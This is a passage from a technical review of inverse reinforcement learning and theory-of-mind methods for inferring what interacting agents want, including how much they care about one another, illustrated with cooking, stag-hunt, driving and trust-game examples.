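where q is the probability that the imitator would take the action, and f is a learned score. Suppose Ada passes the onion 73% of the time and the imitator passes it half the time. The best the discriminator can do is to set exp(f) to 0.73, which makes any given pass 59% likely to be Ada's. The imitator's training favours actions that look like hers, so it starts to pass more often. Once it passes 73% of the time, D is 0.5 and the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.

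By then f is the logarithm of how often Ada takes each action, the trivial estimator Rawat and Rust describe. To get something more useful, Yu and colleagues split f into a reward estimate and a shaping term, g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s), and keep g. The split alone doesn't remove the ambiguity, because g depends on the action and can absorb much of what belongs in the shaping term.

With several agents, Yu and colleagues assume a kind of equilibrium that differs slightly from a QRE. It is the long-run pattern of joint actions that would result if the cooks took turns revising their actions, each responding noisily to what the others were doing at that moment. Ada responds to Ben's current action, rather than to his average behaviour as in a QRE, so their choices can be correlated. The probability of the whole pattern has no convenient formula, so the method multiplies together each agent's probability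 of acting as it did, given what the others did. Yu and colleagues prove that this shortcut gives the right answer with unlimited data.

The method was tested in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent heads for a landmark while an adversary tries to work out which landmark it is and keep the agent away. The learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for an earlier adversarial method. In the cooperative games, the rewards learned for different agents were highly correlated with one another, even though the method had no information that the agents were cooperating.

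These results are for an agent's total reward, which includes any concern for others. Two agents who each want every landmark covered have the same total reward as two agents who each want the other to be happy. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, but λ depends on the size of one reward relative to another. If a method made all of Ben's rewards ten times too large, its estimates would still correlate perfectly with his true rewards, but Ada's concern for him would look ten times too small.

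### Marginal Q-learning

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) replaced the contest with a single score to optimise. Its method, MAMQL, learns the value of each of Ada's actions, averaged over what the others usually do, and applies the noisy choice rule to get her policy. It then calculates the reward those values imply by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of the action. Finally, it fits a reward function whose average over the others' actions matches the implied reward.

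Haynam and colleagues adapted their score from a single-agent method. With β = 1 and plenty of data, maximising it amounts to maximising the average, over Ada's recorded actions, of

log π(a | s) − ¼ × (implied reward)²

The first term favours values that make Ada's recorded actions likely, and the second favours small rewards. Her behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, and the second term settles it. This makes an answer easier to compute, but nothing Ada did suggests that her true rewards are the small ones.

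MAMQL is good at reproducing behaviour. In a game called Gems, two agents earn 1 point for each gem of their own colour and 6 points for each purple gem, but they can collect purple gems only when both are standing on purple gems. Agents trained with MAMQL scored an average of 13.05 each, close to the 14.42 of the experts they learned from, while agents trained with adversarial IRL scored 2.04. MAMQL also nearly matched the experts at a simulated road junction, but scored about half as much as they did in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers often use to study cooperation. Across the three games, the rewards it recovered were between 3 and 300 times closer to the true ones than those recovered by the methods Haynam and colleagues compared it with.

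These tests also didn't measure why an agent wanted something. In this version of Overcooked, both chefs receive 10 points whenever either chef delivers a soup, so a chef who likes to see soup served has the same reward function as one who is pleased because their partner likes it.

MAMQL treats Ben's habits as part of Ada's surroundings, which turns the inference into a series of single-agent problems. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) examine when rewards can be identified precisely in games and auctions, and report that the reward functions they learned there generalise to new settings. They also reduce a problem with N agents to N single-agent problems, and show that the solution can still satisfy standard conditions for rational play, but they caution against learning the rewards naively. The reduction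 makes it easier to find rewards that fit, but Ada's rewards may fit only as long as Ben keeps his old habits.

### Two methods that estimate altruism

Villin and Dimitrakakis designed two methods that use records from several groups at once to estimate intrinsic rewards and altruism levels separately. Both methods are Bayesian. They start with a *prior*, which describes which rewards and altruism levels are plausible before seeing any data, and update it using the records.

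The first, the *direct reward posterior* (DRP), works as follows:

1. Propose an intrinsic reward function and an altruism level for every agent.
2. Combine them into effective rewards for each group.
3. Compute the QRE that these rewards would produce in each group.
4. Score the proposal by how probable the recorded actions are at that QRE, and by how plausible the proposal was under the prior.

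The method then adjusts the proposal slightly to raise its score, adds a little random noise, and repeats. The noise keeps it moving among plausible answers instead of settling on one, and the spread of those answers shows how uncertain the estimate is.

The third step is slow, because every new proposal requires computing a new equilibrium for every group. It can also go wrong if the rewards have more than one QRE, because the algorithm may find one that the cooks aren't playing and give the true rewards a poor score.

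The second method, the *policy-oriented reward posterior* (PORP), avoids computing equilibria. It first estimates each group's policies from the recorded actions alone. Then, for each proposed combination of rewards and altruism levels, it measures how far the estimated policies are from being good responses to one another. The proposal's score falls exponentially with this distance.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two measures of the gap. The *QRE imitation gap* is the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The *policy stability gap* compares each agent's policy with the one the noisy choice rule would give it, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose Ada passes the onion 73% of the time. A proposal that predicts 73% has a gap of 0, one that predicts 50% has a gap of 0.11, and one that predicts 27%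 has a gap of 0.46. The method adds up each agent's gaps over all the states and uses the largest total. This takes less computation than the imitation gap because it doesn't require searching for any agent's best policy.

PORP tolerates departures from a QRE, but it still favours rewards under which the agents come close to playing one, because the policy stability gap is zero only at a QRE. Villin and Dimitrakakis nonetheless present the method as free of the assumption that agents play a QRE.

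### The test in random games

To compare the methods, Villin and Dimitrakakis generated games with 512 states, five actions and random rules for moving between states. Three agents played at a time, drawn from a pool of four, so there were four possible groups. Each agent's altruism level was a random number between −5 and 5. Its intrinsic reward was 1 for randomly chosen state-action pairs and 0 for all others. The agents played at a quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

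Every method received 200 records of 1,000 steps each. DRP and PORP received 50 from each group. Adversarial IRL and MAMQL, which Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted to estimate altruism, received all 200 from one group. They also ran their own methods on a single group. The table shows the average error over ten runs, where random guessing has an expected error of 1.

| Method | Groups observed | Altruism error |
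|---|---|---|
| PORP, policy stability gap | 4 | 0.024 |
| DRP | 4 | 0.040 |
| PORP, QRE imitation gap | 4 | 0.392 |
| DRP | 1 | 0.059 |
| PORP, policy stability gap | 1 | 0.352 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 |
| PORP, QRE imitation gap | 1 | 1.431 |
| Adversarial IRL | 1 | 3.313 |

These are squared errors, so a small value can mean a fairly large miss. If random guessing means picking a level between −5 and 5 with equal probability, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6. That is impressive on such a wide scale, but it is also about the difference between a cook who ignores Ben and the altruist with λ = 2/3 who helps him 73% of the time. On the same assumption, an observer who ignored the data and always answered 0 would score 0.5, better than MAMQL.

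The ranking of the methods was similar for intrinsic rewards. MAMQL's error was about 23 times that of the best version of PORP, even though Villin and Dimitrakakis gave the true value of β to MAMQL and adversarial IRL but not to their own methods.

### Did the observer need several groups?

Changing partners mattered much more for PORP than for DRP. PORP's altruism error was about 15 times larger with one group, and a shortage of data can't explain the increase because the total number of records was the same. DRP's error rose only from 0.040 to 0.059, which is surprising because, in theory, altruism can't be inferred from one group if intrinsic rewards can take any form.

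This is probably because intrinsic rewards were restricted in these games. If λ = 4, and Ada's colleagues average a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in another, an observer who explains her concern for them as personal taste must assume that her own intrinsic rewards for the two states differ by 4. Villin and Dimitrakakis's methods only allow intrinsic rewards between 0 and 1, so they have to attribute at least some of the difference to altruism.

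Under the priors, each agent's tastes are also independent of everyone else's. If Ada seems to prefer the states where her colleagues do well, and this holds across hundreds of states, her own tastes are unlikely to match theirs so closely by chance, so concern for them is a better explanation. This reasoning is sound in a game where a computer drew everyone's tastes separately, but it would be much weaker in a real kitchen, where the cooks may all like tidiness for the same reasons.

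An appendix to the preprint provides some evidence that the priors matter. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior on rewards very weak, both methods recovered altruism poorly, and their estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses. A prior that was too strong also caused problems. In the main test, DRP used a tighter prior on rewards than PORP did, which may help explain why it performed better with a single group.

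DRP's success with one group also didn't carry over to a second set of games, which had only 16 states and four players at a time from a pool of six. Villin and Dimitrakakis found it extremely difficult to infer altruism from a single group in these games, but much easier from five. Groups beyond the fifth helped less because each group then supplied fewer records. DRP became less accurate as the total number of records grew, which they attribute to the difficulty of fitting equilibria to larger datasets. More data should improve a correctly computed Bayesian estimate on average, so the algorithm was probably failing to find the estimates that scored best under its own rule.

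An observer can therefore sometimes rely on strong assumptions about what people want for themselves instead of watching them with a different partner. These assumptions were roughly true in the random games because Villin and Dimitrakakis designed both the games and the priors.

### The test in the kitchen

The second test used the 3,420-state kitchen and its three chefs, who were indifferent or mildly hostile (altruism levels between −0.25 and 0). Each method received 1,000 records, either all from the first two chefs or divided among the three possible pairs of chefs.

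Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one of the first two chefs with an AI partner. It maximised the inferred intrinsic reward of the chef it replaced, plus λ_AI times the inferred intrinsic reward of its teammate. They varied λ_AI from −8 to 8, while the teammate pursued only its own true reward. They compared this AI with an ideal partner that used the true rewards, measuring how much the teammate's total reward differed between the two partners. They also tested *behaviour cloning*, which copies the original chef's actions. DRP was too slow to include.

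| Method | Pairs observed | Altruism error | Error in the partner's actions | Error in the teammate's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP, policy stability gap | 3 | 0.008 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| PORP, policy stability gap | 1 | 0.076 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.080 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With three pairs, PORP produced a partner that was almost as helpful or harmful as the ideal one at every setting, even though its training data included no kind chef. With one pair, its error in the teammate's total reward was 13 times larger. A partner can also act fairly similarly to the ideal one and still serve its teammate badly. Behaviour cloning's actions were closer to the ideal partner's than MAMQL's were, but its error in the teammate's reward was the largest of all, because it copies a mildly hostile chef and can't become kinder when someone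 raises λ_AI.

The altruism error of 0.008 is large relative to the differences between the chefs. If the guessing baseline again picks a level between −5 and 5, the typical miss is about 0.26, as wide as the whole range of the chefs' true levels. Assuming that every chef was selfish would have given a lower error, about 0.002. PORP's estimates showed that the chefs were nowhere near the extremes of the scale, but probably not which of them were hostile. This didn't harm the AI partner's performance, because the partner used the inferred intrinsic rewards and the experimenters set its altruism level.

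### How a kinder setting can do harm

With MAMQL's rewards, the partner left its teammate no better off, and sometimes worse off, as λ_AI rose. Villin and Dimitrakakis don't trace the individual mistakes behind this, but an invented example shows how it can happen.

Suppose Ben enjoys cooking. He brings an onion to the pot, cooks it at the next step, and goes back for another. His true reward is 0 for bringing the onion and 1 for cooking it. An observer who has only ever seen him work with Ada could instead infer these rewards:

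| What Ben does | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Brings an onion to the pot | 0 | 1.8 |
| Cooks it | 1 | −1 |

With γ = 0.9, each round is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the true rewards and 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the inferred rewards. The two sets of rewards differ only by potential shaping, with a potential of 2 for being at the pot with an onion, so both fit Ben's behaviour perfectly.

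Now an AI partner takes Ada's place. According to the inferred rewards, Ben loves bringing onions to the pot and dislikes cooking them. If the AI takes each onion away just as he arrives, he has to fetch another, and each round appears to be worth 1.8 to him instead of 0.9. It is actually worth nothing, because he never gets to cook. At λ_AI = 0 the AI has no reason to do this. Raising λ_AI, which should make the AI kinder, gives more weight to the apparent benefit to Ben. As long as he keeps trying, a high enough λ_AI makes that benefit outweigh the AI's effort, and the AI takes his onions.

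The inferred rewards predicted Ben's behaviour with Ada because she never took the onions. The 1.8 for bringing an onion includes the prospect of still having it at the next step, but the observer recorded it as a reward for the action itself. If the observer had also watched Ben with Cleo, and she had sometimes taken his onions, the inferred rewards would have predicted that he would keep rushing to the pot. Seeing him lose interest instead would have exposed the mistake. Records from several pairs can therefore protect Ben's welfare as well as improve the estimates.

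### How far the results reach

All the agents in these tests were simulated, and in Villin and Dimitrakakis's tests they chose by the rule that DRP assumes and PORP favours. MAMQL assumes the same rule, so the rule doesn't explain its poor results, but it may have put adversarial IRL at a disadvantage. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that it is unclear whether their gap measures capture human irrationality. Haynam and colleagues warn that people may have biases that the noisy choice rule can't represent. The preprint reports that inference became difficult even with simulated agents when their choices were close to random or almost perfectly consistent.

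The games were also small. Villin and Dimitrakakis chose the largest kitchen that would fit in their graphics processor's memory. Their methods need to know how every combination of actions changes the state, so they could not yet handle a real restaurant, where nobody has a complete list of the states. In the random games, DRP took about 1 hour 43 minutes on average, compared with about six minutes for PORP with the policy stability gap.

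The comparison with earlier algorithms is less decisive than the headline figures suggest, because Villin and Dimitrakakis didn't extend MAMQL or adversarial IRL to several groups. The fairest comparison is among methods given data from one group. In that comparison, PORP's altruism error was less than half of MAMQL's in the random games, but the two were nearly equal in the kitchen, at 0.076 and 0.080. Much of PORP's advantage in the kitchen therefore came from having data on more pairs, and a version of MAMQL that fitted one set of tastes and altruism levels to all three pairs might have shared it. Villin and Dimitrakakis also apply their criticism to theory-of-mind methods, but test none of them.

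## How do theory-of-mind models infer what interacting agents want?

Villin and Dimitrakakis's methods assume that the cooks know one another's tastes and have roughly settled into an equilibrium. Theory-of-mind models represent what each cook thinks about the others, so researchers can also apply them to cooks who have just met or who misjudge each other. Many of these models use *Bayesian inverse planning*, which works backwards from acts to goals and beliefs. The observer applies Bayes' rule to a list of possible goals, multiplying each goal's prior probability by the chance that an agent who plans reasonably well for that goal would have acted as this one did, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

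Suppose Ada is either a helper, who wants Ben to finish his soup, or indifferent to him. Before watching her, the observer gives these a 20% and an 80% chance. A crate is blocking Ben's way to the pot. A helper would move it 60% of the time and an indifferent cook 10% of the time (these numbers are only illustrative). If Ada moves the crate, the probability that she is a helper becomes

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

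If she then wipes her own counter, which both kinds of cook would do equally often, the probability stays at 60%. If she clears a second crate from Ben's path, it rises to 90%.

The result depends on which goals the observer considers. A strategist, meaning a selfish cook who expects Ben to return the favour, might also move each crate 60% of the time. If the observer had started with a 20% chance for the strategist, 20% for the helper and 60% for the indifferent cook, then after seeing both crates moved it would assign 48% each to the strategist and the helper.

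Often the observer doesn't know what Ben wants either. When Ada takes the onions off his counter, she hinders him if he is making soup but may help him if he is about to roll out pastry. The observer therefore considers every combination of the two cooks' goals and updates their probabilities together.

People seem able to infer what other agents want. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (2023), participants watched a virtual predator and worked out how much it valued different features of its surroundings. A Bayesian IRL model explained their inferences, which they then used to collect rewards while avoiding the predator. *Too many cooks* (2020) similarly lets artificial agents infer what their partners intend to do and decide whether to join in or work on something else.

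### Helping and hindering as goals

To put "helper" on the list, a model needs to define helping. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, define it as acting to raise another agent's expected reward. If Ada has a social goal towards Ben, her reward is

R_Ada = ρ × (Ben's expected reward) − (cost of Ada's action)

where ρ is positive if she is helping and negative if she is hindering. She calculates Ben's expected reward from her own model of what he wants and how he plans.

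ρ plays the same role as the altruism level, λ, but the model restricts what else Ada can want. An agent with a social goal wants nothing for itself except to save effort, and an agent with a goal of its own doesn't care about anyone else. The model therefore excludes a cook who loves the work and also likes Ben. This makes inference much easier, because the observer can't explain Ada's help as a personal taste for kitchens in which Ben does well. The model also leaves out return favours, since the agent receiving help pursues only objects and doesn't represent the helper's goals.

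Ullman and colleagues tested the model on animations of a large and a small agent in a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted one of these objects, but about 40% of its moves failed. The large agent could push the small one and, in half of the scenes, could also move a boulder. Twenty adults watched 24 scenes, each cut off at four points, and judged whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was helping or hindering the small agent.

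In one scene, the large agent passes over both objects, so it could want either. It then steps off one object and blocks the small agent's path to that object. People's answers and the model's probabilities both then shifted strongly toward hindering.

For comparison, Ullman and colleagues built a second model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, and fitted it to the participants' answers. This table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's judgements of the large agent.

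| Judgement | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping as opposed to hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Cues work well for objects because an agent that wants a flower usually moves towards it. But helping can take many forms. The large agent might push the small one, clear its path or step aside. When Ullman and colleagues fitted the cue model to scenes without a moving boulder and tested it on scenes with one, its correlation with people's judgements was only 0.42. Although they also chose the inverse planning model's range of reward strengths to suit the animations, its most probable goal after the full videos matched people's favourite answer in 23 of the 24 scenes.

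The model and people sometimes disagree about what counts as evidence of helping. In one scene, the large agent pushes the small one a single step towards the flower and then leaves for the tree. People saw this as strong evidence of helping, but it was not strong evidence under the model, because the small agent was already so close to the flower that a helper could have saved itself the effort. The model's helpers also give up when success is impossible, whereas people often help anyway. People may therefore treat a friendly gesture as evidence of goodwill even when it achieves very little.

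All these comparisons test the models against people's judgements. The comparisons are good evidence that people attribute social goals by reasoning about plans, but they can't show how often people attribute the right motive. If someone helps in order to get a favour in return, for example, an observer and the model could agree on the motive and both be wrong.

### Reasoning about someone who is reasoning about you

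The large agent in the maze had to predict a small agent that wasn't trying to work out the large agent's goals, whereas real cooks try to predict each other. *MuMA-ToM* (2024), a paper on inferring the goals and beliefs of interacting agents, represents this with levels. At level 0, Ada has beliefs only about the state of the kitchen. At level 1, she also has beliefs about Ben's goal and about what he believes is in the kitchen and where. She could therefore realise that he is looking in the fridge for onions because he doesn't know she has moved them.

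Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) showed in *Game Theory of Mind* how depth of reasoning can change what people do without changing what they want. They used a stag hunt, in which a hunter can catch a rabbit alone but needs a partner to catch the more valuable stag. A first-order hunter ignores the partner's goals and treats the partner's movements as random. A second-order hunter assumes that the partner is first-order, a third-order hunter assumes that the partner is second-order, and so on.

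Suppose Ada and Ben are hunting and, using invented numbers, a stag is worth 20 to each of them and a rabbit is worth 10 to whoever catches it. A first-order Ada thinks Ben wanders at random. If he is far from the stag, she might give him a 30% chance of getting there in time. Going for the stag is then worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 to her, so she chases a rabbit. If he is already beside the stag, she might give him an 80% chance of still being there. Going for the stag is then worth 0.8 × 20 = 16, so she joins him.

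A second-order Ada realises that Ben would follow the same rule, so if she goes to the stag first, he will see her there and come over. If she thinks he would do this 90% of the time, going for the stag is worth 18 to her even while he is far away. Her rewards are the same as before. Only her prediction of Ben's moves has changed, which changes the transition probabilities in Q.

Yoshida and colleagues then had six people hunt in a grid maze with two computer partners, a first-order one that mostly chased rabbits and a fifth-order one that pursued the stag. Each person played 40 rounds, earning 10 points for a rabbit or 20 for a stag, plus a bonus for speed. The researchers fitted sixteen models to the choices. In eight, the player reasoned at a fixed depth. In the other eight, the player estimated the partner's depth from its moves and then reasoned one step further. The second group explained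 the choices better, and the best model in it allowed players to consider partners up to the fifth order.

I trust the exact depth of five less than the evidence that players adapted to their partners. The cooperative computer was fifth-order, so players had no reason to go beyond sixth order. In a simpler simulated stag hunt, hunters of the fourth order and above valued their options almost identically. Yoshida and colleagues note that earlier studies, mostly of one-off games, found depths of about one and a half to three, although those studies counted steps differently.

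They also didn't infer what the players wanted. They assumed that every player valued a stag at twice as much as a rabbit, and inferred depth of reasoning from that assumption. The assumption matters because Yoshida and colleagues show that a selfish hunter who reasons deeply can behave exactly like a more naive hunter who cares about others. They take the values that guide the deep reasoner and calculate which rewards would give a first-order hunter the same values. In the example, a first-order Ada values going after the stag at 6, so she would need an extra reward of 12 to value it at 18. In their simulation, the extra reward made states more attractive when they rewarded the partner, as if the hunter were pleased for the partner.

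The two hunters behave identically only once play has settled. If a new partner chases rabbits, the deep reasoner will notice and change strategy, while the naive altruist will continue as before. The players in the experiment adjusted to each computer, so Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the players were reasoning about their partners. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the players were selfish. Someone who cares about her partner can also learn what he is likely to do, and the 16 models didn't include a player like that.

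Attitudes to risk also make inference harder, because hunting the stag is a gamble on the partner. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* (2021) analyses a stag hunt in which hunters misjudge probabilities as people often do. In one such game, the value of the stag also rises with depth of reasoning. An observer might therefore need to estimate both each hunter's attitude to risk and their depth of reasoning.

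### Inferring depth and rewards together

An observer who knows neither an agent's rewards nor its depth of reasoning can estimate both at once. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, do this for drivers merging into traffic. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary and maximises immediate reward. A level-1 driver expects the others to behave like level-0 drivers, and a level-2 driver expects them to behave like level-1 drivers. Drivers above level 0 choose by the noisy choice rule.

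The method starts with a guess at how much each driver cares about progress, comfort and safety, then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate how a driver with these rewards would act at each level.
2. Use Bayes' rule to estimate each driver's level in each recording.
3. Adjust the rewards to make the recorded actions more likely, giving more weight to the more probable levels.

Suppose a driver speeds up to merge. Under the current reward estimates, a level-1 driver would do this 20% of the time and a level-2 driver 60% of the time. If these are the only two levels and both were equally likely beforehand, the driver now has a 25% chance of being level-1 and a 75% chance of being level-2. So when the method adjusts the rewards to make the observed action more likely, it gives the level-2 model three times as much weight as the level-1 model.

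Tian and colleagues first tested their method on simulated agents whose true rewards they knew. They generated 30 interactions in a version of Pac-Man and 30 in a merging game, and the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones. They call the comparison with other methods on these simulations a sanity check, because the simulated agents reasoned exactly as their method assumes.

Tian and colleagues then used recordings of real drivers, whose true rewards nobody knew. They trained the method on 30 merges and tested how well it reproduced 15 new ones. They compared it with a method that assumes everyone reasons one step deep, and with another that treats one driver as the leader and the other as the follower.

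| Method | Average distance from the real paths | Correct on whether a driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Infers each driver's level | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone reasons one step deep | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

In one of the new merges, the real drivers both sped up before one gave way. When both simulated drivers reasoned one step deep, they each tried to yield and got stuck. Inferring the drivers' depth of reasoning avoided this, although 15 merges are too few to establish the size of the advantage. A model can also predict new merges well with the wrong rewards, because an error in depth can compensate for an error in what the driver wants.

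The inferred rewards are plausible. The merging driver balanced safety, progress and comfort, while the driver with right of way put more weight on progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues point out that drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to others. When they instead assumed that everyone reasoned one step deep, the inferred motives changed, and both drivers appeared to care mainly about safety and comfort.

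But none of the three features measures the other driver's reward. A driver may leave a gap to be considerate to a stranger or to protect their own car, and in both cases the method can only increase the weight on safety. It doesn't estimate altruism, although it can separate depth of reasoning from the rewards it includes.

### Estimating what teammates think of each other

Agents at the same depth can still hold different beliefs about what their partners want. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) introduces MIRL-ToM, a method for teams whose members may be working together for the first time. The observer starts with a list of possible reward functions for each teammate, called *profiles*. After each action, the method uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of what an attentive colleague would believe about the teammate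 who acted.

The method then infers one agent's rewards at a time using *maximum-entropy IRL*, which assumes that the probability of a whole course of action increases exponentially with its total reward. It simulates the agent with a trial set of rewards, while the simulated teammate acts according to the estimated beliefs. If the real agent searches rooms more often than the simulated one, the method increases the reward for searching. It keeps adjusting the rewards until the real and simulated agents do each thing about equally often.

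Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated rescue team whose true rewards they knew. A medic and an explorer search a grid for victims. The medic can treat victims and call for help, but both must be present to evacuate anyone. The researchers generated 16 records of 25 steps each. They then inferred the rewards using different sets of profiles for the teammate, including one set that contained only the teammate's true rewards. The explorer's results show how much the choice mattered:

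| What the explorer gets reward for | True weight | Only the true profile | True, opposite and random profiles | Random, task-focused and social profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being close to a medic who has called for help | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Responding to a call for help is the closest thing here to a social preference. Its estimated weight ranged from almost zero to more than double the true value, and was furthest below the true value when the observer knew the medic's rewards exactly. The medic's estimated weight on evacuating victims was between 0.25 and 0.28, compared with a true value of 0.63, while its estimated weight on waiting was at least 0.23, compared with a true value of 0.03.

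Wu and colleagues argue that the learned rewards still capture the relative importance of some features, and that comparing behaviour is a better test. By that standard the method did well. On a measure of how far the explorer's learned choices differed from its true ones, all three sets of profiles scored between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.32 for an explorer with the opposite goals. But one set estimated the response to calls almost perfectly, and it reproduced that part of the explorer's behaviour less accurately than a set that more than doubled the response. A close match in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the method has recovered why the explorer helps. Each result also comes from only 16 records, so some of the variation may be chance.

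In another test, the simulated agents didn't know each other's rewards and had to learn about each other as they worked. MIRL-ToM again reproduced how often they took each action. This is an advance on methods that assume agents already know each other's rewards, although the published results for this test compare only behaviour, not the learned weights. The method depends heavily on its list of profiles. Under the assumption that each agent believed its teammate had the opposite goals, the learned rewards never converged.

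### Beliefs and values in people and monkeys

In *Unveiling the latent dynamics in social cognition with multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning*, Chen, Radulescu and Wu (2024) estimated both what agents value and what they expect of each other. Their method uses a probabilistic model of how deeply agents reason, and reduces computation by breaking the value of a joint situation into simpler parts. They first tested it on simulated agents foraging together, whose values and beliefs were known, and report that it recovered both.

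They also applied the method to people cooperating in a hallway task and to monkeys in a task without cooperation. For the people, it produced maps of the places each person seemed to be aiming for, which changed as they got better at the task. It also produced a map of how the two people's positions mattered in combination, which was related to the task's key states even though the method had no access to the rules. The monkeys' inferred predictions about each other correlated with their social hierarchy.

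Nobody knew the true values or beliefs of the people or the monkeys, so Chen and colleagues had to rely on these indirect checks. The link to social rank suggests that the method detected something real about the animals' relationships. It doesn't show that the inferred predictions were correct, because dominant and subordinate monkeys may also differ in how much they move or how closely they watch each other. A map showing that two people's positions matter together also doesn't identify their motives. Someone may value standing near a partner because the task requires it, because they enjoy the company, or because it helps the partner.

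### Newer approaches

In most of these methods, researchers decide in advance which goals, beliefs or depths of reasoning an agent might have. *AutoToM* (2025) automates building the agent model used to infer someone's mental state. To explain why Ada took the onions away, an automated method could consider her beliefs about Ben's recipe even if no researcher had thought of them. This might reduce the risk of leaving out the true explanation, but it wouldn't by itself show whether a helper or a strategist was moving the crates.

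Another approach treats what people notice as partly a choice. Rawat and Rust describe models in which an agent decides how closely to look at a situation by weighing the benefit of better information against the effort of getting it. The observer then jointly estimates the agent's rewards and the effort that getting information takes. This could help with the busy cook, who looks nearly indifferent because she often fails to notice that Ben needs something. Attention can also be evidence of concern, since a cook who cares more about Ben has more reason to check on him.

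Other researchers train neural networks to predict the behaviour of many different agents, an approach that Rawat and Rust contrast with Bayesian theory-of-mind models. The networks are easier to apply at a large scale, but they don't recover an explicit reward function.

Researchers are also trying to move beyond small grids. Tian and colleagues had to divide their road and the cars' speeds into 250,000 discrete states, and they list handling continuous movement as a limitation of their method. *MA-UITD* infers rewards from existing recordings of continuous social behaviour, which suits freely moving animals.

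Real observers also choose what to watch. *Selective observation following betrayal shapes the social inference landscape* (2026) studies how these choices affect what people infer after a betrayal. Suppose Ada lets Ben down once and he stops paying attention to her. He then has no new evidence for a Bayesian update, so he could go on thinking badly of her however many crates she moves for him.

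## Where do theory-of-mind models attribute the wrong motive?

If an observer's theory-of-mind model is wrong about what an agent thinks, the observer will often be wrong about her motives too. If Ada plans further ahead than the observer assumes, or has different beliefs about Ben, the observer has to attribute the behaviour this leaves unexplained to her rewards. Ada may also know that someone is trying to infer her motives, and choose her actions with that in mind.

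### Mistaking foresight for kindness

An observer who assumes that people think only about the present will misread a favour done to get something back later as concern for the other person. To avoid this error, Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, estimated how far ahead people plan as well as how much they care about fairness.

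They used a ten-round version of the trust game. In each round the sender, called the investor, receives 20 points, and a trustee decides how much of the tripled investment to return. The model represents concern for the partner by a *guilt* parameter, α. A player who earns more than their partner in a round loses α points of satisfaction for each point of the difference. While a player is ahead, guilt works like an altruism level of λ = α/(1 − α), so α = 0.4 corresponds to λ = 2/3, the altruist in the earlier kitchen examples. A player who is behind cares only about their own earnings. The model allows α to be 0, 0.4 or 1.

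Suppose Ada invests all 20 points, so Ben has 60 to divide. The table shows what each option is worth to him in that round.

| Ben returns | α = 0 | α = 0.4 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 34 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If this is the only round, Ben prefers an even split only when α = 1. At the choice precision Hula and colleagues assumed (β = 1/3), he would return exactly half about 0.004% of the time when α = 0, 7% when α = 0.4 and 93% when α = 1.

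Now suppose one more round will follow, and Ada will invest everything again if Ben returns half but nothing if he doesn't. With α = 0, keeping all the money earns Ben 60 in total. Returning half earns him 30 now and 60 in the last round, so he returns half. An observer who thinks Ben considers only the current round, and who initially considers the three values of α equally likely, will now be 93% sure that α = 1.

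Hula and colleagues therefore modelled players as planning 0, 2 or 7 rounds ahead. Planning ahead is hard to compute because each player has to work out how a move will change what the other believes in later rounds. Earlier studies of this game had allowed for only two rounds of planning. The new method samples possible continuations of the game instead of working through them all. Hula and colleagues report that including the planning horizon classifies real players better and reveals differences in behaviour that earlier models did not capture.

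Their model also includes depth of reasoning. A level-0 player tries to learn how much guilt the partner feels, but assumes that the partner responds only to the current round. A level-1 player realises that the partner is learning about them too. A level-0 investor therefore makes the short-sighted observer's mistake. She updates her beliefs cautiously, so one even split after a full investment raises her probability for α = 1 only from 33% to 48%. Nine in a row would raise it to 78%, even if Ben were completely selfish. Deeper players can make the same mistake, because everyone in the model assumes that their partner plans as far ahead as they do, so a player who never looks past the current round will read a strategic repayment as a sign of guilt.

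Some settings of the model lead to identical behaviour, so they can't be distinguished with any amount of data from this game. A level-0 trustee believes that his repayments can't influence the investor, so his planning horizon has no effect on what he does. A level-2 trustee behaves like a level-1 trustee, and a level-1 investor behaves like a level-0 investor. Other settings are hard to distinguish. Values of α above 0.5 tend to produce much the same behaviour as α = 1, and a planning horizon of four rounds looks much like one of nine.

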